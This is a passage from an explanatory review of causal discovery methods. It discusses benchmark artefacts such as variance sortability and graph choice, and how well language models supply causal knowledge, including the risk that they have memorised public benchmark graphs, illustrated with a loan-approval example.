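In many simulations, each variable adds its own noise to the variation it inherits from its causes, so variance grows from cause to effect. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) showed that sorting the variables by variance can then recover their causal order. Some well-regarded methods benefited from this pattern and did worse once the researchers put all the variables on the same scale. A real lender can't rely on the pattern, because recording savings in cents instead of dollars multiplies their variance by 10,000 without changing what causes them.

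Researchers disagree about whether the pattern is only a flaw of simulations. Kugler and colleagues cite evidence that some real data have it and ask why nobody treats it as one more assumption. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) reports that two real systems, a river and a Causal Chamber, lie at opposite extremes, and argues that this suggests the simulations are unrealistic. This evidence suggests that a user would need to know a lot about her data before relying on variance.

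The choice of test graphs can also favour a method. Benchmarks often draw graphs at random, and few other graphs imply the same independences as a typical random graph. Kugler and colleagues tested FLOP, which recovers only a class of equivalent graphs, by picking one graph from that class at random. On random graphs with non-Gaussian noise, FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables without colliders, where 50 graphs are equivalent. The loan example is a short chain of this kind, so a good score on random graphs would be weak evidence that a method would work for the bank.

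Rescaling the simulated variables hides the pattern in their variances but introduces another bias, because it brings the data closer to violating faithfulness and so hurts methods that depend on it. Kugler and colleagues suspect that no benchmark can be neutral. They want researchers to weaken each assumption gradually and report where each method starts to fail.

### Causal knowledge from text

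*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models pick up causal knowledge from the causal claims in scientific writing. It cites a 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues in which GPT-4 identified the direction of cause and effect between pairs of variables far more often than expected by chance.

Models can also learn how to experiment from records of others' experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents trained only to imitate an expert could discover and use causal links that never appeared in their training data. Language models could also apply strategies for intervening after seeing a few examples with explanations. But the agents had to be able to intervene during the test, so these results don't show that a model can find new causal links from records alone.

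Critics call language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims from their training data. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes knowing causal facts from working out what a set of correlations implies. Someone who needs a causal graph can still use a repeated claim if it is true, but repetition doesn't help with relationships that nobody has written about.

Models may also mistake related wording for causation. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models could tell when one statement explains another, and found that they tended to answer yes when the statements shared vocabulary or concepts. Larger models recognised more of the real explanations but also accepted more false ones. Today's models are considerably stronger than those tested, so the size of the problem may have changed.

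This ability is hard to measure because the standard test graphs are public. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found strong signs that models had memorised several of them. The evidence differs between graphs and models. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano to write out some of these graphs, and the model reproduced a small one about lung disease almost perfectly and the others barely or not at all.

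Two studies that combine language models with data found no sign that memorisation explained their results. *DMCD* (2026) tested for this by asking its model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers and identify the datasets. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found no larger gains on graphs that were easier to recognise, but calls this check inconclusive, partly because a language model did the scoring.

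Combining data with a language model makes sense because their errors differ. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model working alone found most of the true arrows in several public graphs but also proposed too many false ones. Data can remove some false arrows by showing that two variables are independent, and a language model can suggest arrow directions that the data don't determine.

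In the loan example, a language model would probably have learned that a steady wage helps people save, which counts against the story in which savings come first. Choosing between stories A and B is harder because general knowledge is compatible with both. Some courses help people find work, and some employers send their staff on courses. The answer depends on how this bank's applicants came to take this course, and a model could learn that from text only if somebody had investigated it and written it down.
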